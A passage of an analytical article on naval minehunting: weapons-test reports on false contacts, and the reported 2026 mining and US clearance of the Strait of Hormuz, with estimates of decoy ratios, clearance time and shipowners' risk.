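The test produced no data on whether Knifefish could tell mines from clutter, which is the larger gap for anyone worried about decoys. Software that reported almost every object would score well on detection in such a test. On two missions, a second vehicle worked in neighbouring water with no mine targets, where any mine-like contacts would almost certainly have been false alarms. But the Navy sent it there to check that two vehicles could operate without interfering with each other, and DOT&E published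 no count of its contacts. The full results are classified.

Knifefish also missed the Navy's reliability target. Hardware failures ended two sorties early, and faults in the analysis equipment delayed the results. Such faults would be more disruptive in a field of decoys, because the vehicle would need more trips to inspect everything.

### False contacts in an earlier system

The Remote Minehunting System was an uncrewed, partly submerged vehicle that towed a sonar. In its report for fiscal 2013, DOT&E said that in two of its three search modes, the sonar exceeded the Navy's limit for "false classification density", the number of objects wrongly classified as mine-like per unit of area searched. DOT&E warned that many false targets, together with errors in measuring depth, would reduce the ship's minehunting capability.

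The Navy cancelled the system in 2016 after about two decades of development, following serious reliability problems. DOT&E wrote that year that the Navy had still not demonstrated a fix for the false classifications. In trials in 2015, crews had also created extra work by passing several contacts on the same mine to the system that identifies and neutralises mines. If every contact in the example with decoys appeared on the list twice and nobody noticed, inspections would take 214 hours instead of 107. These results are evidence that false contacts matter, but they don't measure how present equipment performs, because the Navy has since moved to a newer version of the sonar.

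### The fiscal 2025 report

The Navy's current package for littoral combat ships combines an uncrewed boat that tows a sonar or sweeping gear with helicopters that carry a mine-detecting laser and a neutralisation system. The Navy ran no operational tests of it in fiscal 2025. The test office, DOT&E, said in *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* that it could not determine whether the package was effective, because it had too little performance data on the two helicopter systems. The Navy had put both into service in fiscal 2016 without the usual full operational test. It later supplied some data from fleet use, but not enough, and its programme office does not plan to do the missing evaluation.

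Because of that gap, effectiveness has been neither shown nor ruled out. Several retired Navy captains and defence analysts nevertheless told Military Times (2026) that the new ships were less effective than the minesweepers they replaced. DOT&E also still rated the uncrewed sweeping system "not operationally suitable", a judgement about whether crews can depend on it in service. This matters in a field of decoys because harmless objects affect sweeping less than they affect other clearance methods.

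None of these public reports describes a test with deliberate decoys. The harmless objects in the Sequim Bay trials were not decoys either.

### The clearance of the Strait of Hormuz

The strait is 21 miles wide at its narrowest point. Ships normally pass through two lanes, each about two miles wide, known together as the Traffic Separation Scheme.

Before 2026, US officials had found it hard to tell real mining in the Strait of Hormuz from a bluff. In January 2008, sailors on two Iranian speedboats appeared to throw something into the path of US warships, and the United States thought they might have been pretending to lay a mine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PERSIAN GULF* (2008). Two US officials told Reuters, in a report carried by gCaptain, that the government had not ruled out that Iran's loading of mines in 2025 was a ruse.

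War began in late February 2026, and Iran soon announced that it was closing the strait. Israeli and US officials later told Axios that the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy had also ordered mines laid in the main shipping lanes (*That sucker is open*). By 12 March, US officials had confirmed a small amount of mine-laying, according to The Maritime Executive's *Iranians Commence Mining in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). CBS News (2026) put the number of mines that month at about a dozen.

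A ceasefire followed on 8 April, but Iran laid more mines later that month. Axios' *Iran deploys more mines in the Strait of Hormuz, sources say* (2026) noted that nobody outside the operation knew whether all of the first batch had been found. A person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that Pentagon officials had told lawmakers in a classified briefing that clearance would probably take six months.

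In May, the head of the US Navy, Admiral Daryl Caudle, told Congress that full-scale clearance required an "uncontested environment", as Fabey reported in *US Navy forces must wait for 'uncontested environment' to clear mines*. Small teams were nevertheless at work in a covert operation that lasted four months and took place mostly at night, according to Stephen N R, relaying the Financial Times. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched with sonar, and divers or robotic craft then destroyed the suspected mines.

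A memorandum signed by Iran and the United States on 17 June called for Iran to clear the mines within 30 days. On 26 June, Arsenio Dominguez, head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations' shipping agency, said at a UN press conference that there could be around 80 mines in the main lanes. Iran had not removed the mines when the agreement collapsed, and the US operation continued.

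On 25 August, President Trump announced that the Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Later that week, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), made the narrower claim that US forces had cleared the recognised shipping lanes. gCaptain pointed out that the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to merchant ships, was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes. The center also said that surveys and clearance were continuing throughout the strait.

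The threat of new mines remained. On 30 August, US forces struck two launchers on Iran's Larak Island that CENTCOM said were loaded with rockets carrying sea mines. On 29 November, a US aircraft destroyed an uncrewed Iranian boat before it laid any mines, according to a CENTCOM release in Salina Post's *U.S. forces destroy Iranian sea drone in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Another strike followed on 3 December, and CENTCOM said the next day that the international lanes remained clear, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines* (2026).

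### Eleven mines among more than 200 objects

US officials told Axios in August that the operation had swept more than 200 mine-like objects from the main lane. Only 11 were mines, and only "a few" of those had been properly deployed. The operation therefore swept at least 17 harmless objects for every mine.

This is close to the 4.4% in the invented example with 200 decoys, but ordinary clutter could easily produce the same ratio. Naval Mine Warfare's *80 Sea Mines Could Take Months to Clear* (2026), an article on a specialist site, puts the area of the two lanes at about 64 square nautical miles. Two hundred objects in that area would be about three per square nautical mile. The lowest clutter class on the US planning scale runs from 0 to 14 per square nautical mile, so even a seabed in that class could hold several hundred mine-like objects across the two lanes without any decoys. The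 article lists lost anchors, shipping containers, fishing gear and rubbish thrown from ships among the likely causes of contacts.

Axios did not report what the harmless objects were or whether Iran had laid any of them on purpose. Some may have been decoys, but the count is not evidence that they were. A badly deployed mine can take a crew as much time as a decoy, because someone has to approach it to learn that it does not work.

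The ratio also doesn't measure how well the recognition software performed. The published figures leave out the harmless objects it correctly rejected and any mines it missed, and they don't separate its decisions from those of analysts and divers. No public result shows whether Project AMMO's rapid model updates helped in the strait.

### Why the counts differ

The published numbers cover different things.

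| Reported in 2026 | Number | What it describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | About 12 | Mines in the strait | CBS News |
| April | Fewer than 100 | Experts' estimate before the second round of mining | Axios |
| June | About 80 | Mines in the main lanes | United Nations |
| August | Dozens | Mines laid in the main lanes | Axios |
| August | More than 100 | Suspected mines located by underwater drones | Axios |
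| August | More than 200 | Mine-like objects swept from the main lane, including 11 mines | Axios |

The figures of "dozens" and "more than 100" come from Axios' *Trump*, a report on the president's announcement. The figure of 200, which appeared a few days later, may be a more complete count or may include objects that nobody had strongly suspected of being mines. If the 11 mines came from a list of only 100 suspects, the share would be about 11% instead of 5.5%.

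The IMO's figure is an estimate of what Iran laid, whereas the 11 are mines that US forces say they found. Dominguez relied on information from others and said he could not give a precise number. Such estimates can be far off even when someone has watched the mine-laying. Axios reported that Iran's small boats carry two to four mines each, so 20 observed trips could mean 40 to 80 mines, or fewer if some trips were bluffs.

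Missed mines could also explain the difference. If Iran had laid 80 mines in the lanes and the crews had found 11, they would have found only 14%. That would be a very poor result for four months of searching with high-resolution sonar, so much of the difference probably comes from an estimate that was too high. But US allies privately estimated that Iran had laid 80 to 150 mines and doubted that the operation had cleared them all, according to gCaptain's *US Commander Declares Hormuz Shipping Lanes Are Mine-Free*. A person familiar with the US position called those figures outdated.

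CENTCOM counted about 1,500 protected transits by late August and more than 4,000 by the end of November, or roughly 2,500 in between. If all of those later transits had used the cleared lanes and none had set off a mine, the risk for a single transit would very probably be below about 0.12% (three divided by the number of safe transits gives the upper limit at 95% confidence). CENTCOM has not said how many ships used those lanes instead of the southern channel near Oman, so the calculation can't yet be applied to the lanes.

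On 4 December, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that three tankers had struck mines since the previous night. Schuler wrote in *U.S. Destroys Second Iranian Mine-Laying Drone as Hormuz Threat Persists* (2026) that nobody had independently substantiated similar claims made that week, and that the recent attacks documented by maritime authorities involved projectiles. Naval experts also doubted Iran's daily claims in November, according to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026).

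### Delay from inspection and delay from hostile fire

The four months reflect the fighting as well as the time needed to inspect 200 objects. In RAND's *Clearing Mines in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the mine-warfare specialist Scott Savitz estimated that clearance might take days if the strait was quiet but months if Iran was still firing, because the vessels that hunt mines move slowly, follow predictable patterns and can barely defend themselves. Caudle said that combat made the work difficult or impossible, but that it was "tedious and slow" anyway.

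Naval Mine Warfare assumes a vehicle whose sonar covers a strip 80 metres wide. Such a vehicle would have to travel about 1,500 nautical miles to cover both lanes once, which would take roughly 375 hours at 4 knots. Inspecting 200 objects at half an hour each would take another 100 hours, compared with 5.5 hours for the 11 mines alone. Hostile fire doesn't change these totals, but it can limit the crew's working time, for example to six hours a night.

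| Objects to inspect | Working around the clock | Working six hours a night |
|---|---|---|
| 11 mines | 16 days | 63 days |
| 11 mines and 189 harmless objects | 20 days | 79 days |

In this example, hostile fire quadruples the clearance time, while the harmless objects add only about a quarter. But those objects add four days in a quiet strait and 16 when the crew can work only at night, and the crew risks attack on each extra night. Decoys are therefore more useful to a minelayer who can also shoot at the clearance force.

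The real operation used several vehicles, which would shorten all four figures, but other work would lengthen them. Naval Mine Warfare estimated that the search alone would take at least four to five weeks, including data analysis, recovery and battery changes, even if it found no mines. Nobody outside the operation can tell how the actual four months were spent, because there is no public log of hours searched, hours spent on inspections and nights lost to attacks.

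### How suspected mines stop shipping

An announced minefield can keep ships away before anyone has confirmed a mine. *Mine warfare and mind games* (Finley, Toropin and McHugh, 2026) quotes the naval scholar Emma Salisbury: "You just have to make people believe that you've laid mines." Savitz told RAND that "the number of mines you need to create an effective minefield is zero". In late April, the Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether Iran had laid any mines in the strait. By then, traffic had fallen from more than 100 ships a day to single digits on most days.

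This reaction can be rational. Suppose a shipowner thinks there is a 20% chance that a lane contains the ten mines from the earlier example and an 80% chance that it contains none. If the mines are there and none have been cleared, the risk of setting one off is 40%, so the owner's overall estimate of the risk is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. US officials said that drones or missiles had hit about 2% of the ships passing through the strait in the month before the August announcement. An owner could reasonably accept the known danger of the southern channel and refuse to enter the main lane, even if the main lane had no mines.

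Suspected mines can also steer traffic. Caudle said in July that the mining was meant to push merchant ships towards Iran's shore, where Iran could control them and collect tolls (Schuler, *Iran Mining Hormuz to Funnel Ships Into Its Waters, U.S. Navy Says*, 2026). In April, insurers were already adding a clause requiring owners to contact the Iranian authorities before a voyage, the insurance broker Dylan Mortimer told the Associated Press.

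By September, war-risk insurance could cost up to ten times its prewar price, or about $10 million for a typical supertanker. In IMO's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), Dominguez had complained in July that prices were not adjusting as conditions improved. These prices reflect more than the mine threat because, as Mortimer explained, the insurers' clause also covered missiles, drones and seizures. Stephen N R reported that maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes during the conflict up to early September.

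### Why clearance statements may not restore confidence

How far an announcement should reassure an owner depends on whether the same announcement would have come with mines still in the water. Return to the owner who put the chance of a minefield at 20%. If the owner thinks that the United States would certainly announce a clear lane when it was empty, and has a 10% chance of doing so by mistake when all ten mines were still there, the announcement lowers the chance of a minefield to

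0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 2.4%

and the risk of a transit from 8% to about 1%. If the owner thinks that Washington would make the announcement either way, the risk stays at 8%.

Shipowners had reasons in August to doubt that the mines were gone. Trump had already declared the strait open a week before announcing their removal, and the Joint Maritime Information Center still treated mines as an active hazard, gCaptain reported. The clearance work had also been so discreet that Chatham House's *Why demining the Strait of Hormuz will be difficult* (2026) reported that large-scale clearance had not begun as of late June. Gulf News' *Hormuz passage* reports that shipping associations wanted independent confirmation before a full return. Publishing the tracks, dates and estimated detection probability of each survey would give owners better evidence, but it would also show Iran which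 areas the searchers had covered least well.

Iran can easily cast doubt on a good clearance. Salisbury predicted in April that it would only have to reply, "you haven't found them all yet". A senior Iranian official later claimed that only Tehran knew where all the mines were. Even a shipowner who fully believed the August announcement would have to consider mines laid since then. The strikes on the two mine-laying boats are evidence that Iran was still trying to lay mines and that US forces were watching.

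Savitz expected shipping companies to accept some risk eventually because the trade is so lucrative, and noted that navies don't have to remove every mine. Traffic recovered somewhat, but ships under CENTCOM protection made only 37 transits over 25 and 26 August, compared with an average of about 138 transits a day by all ships in 2025. The Maritime Executive's *IMO* (2026) found the industry still hesitant on 28 August. Drones and missiles were still hitting tankers, so many owners would probably have stayed away even if they had known the mines were gone.
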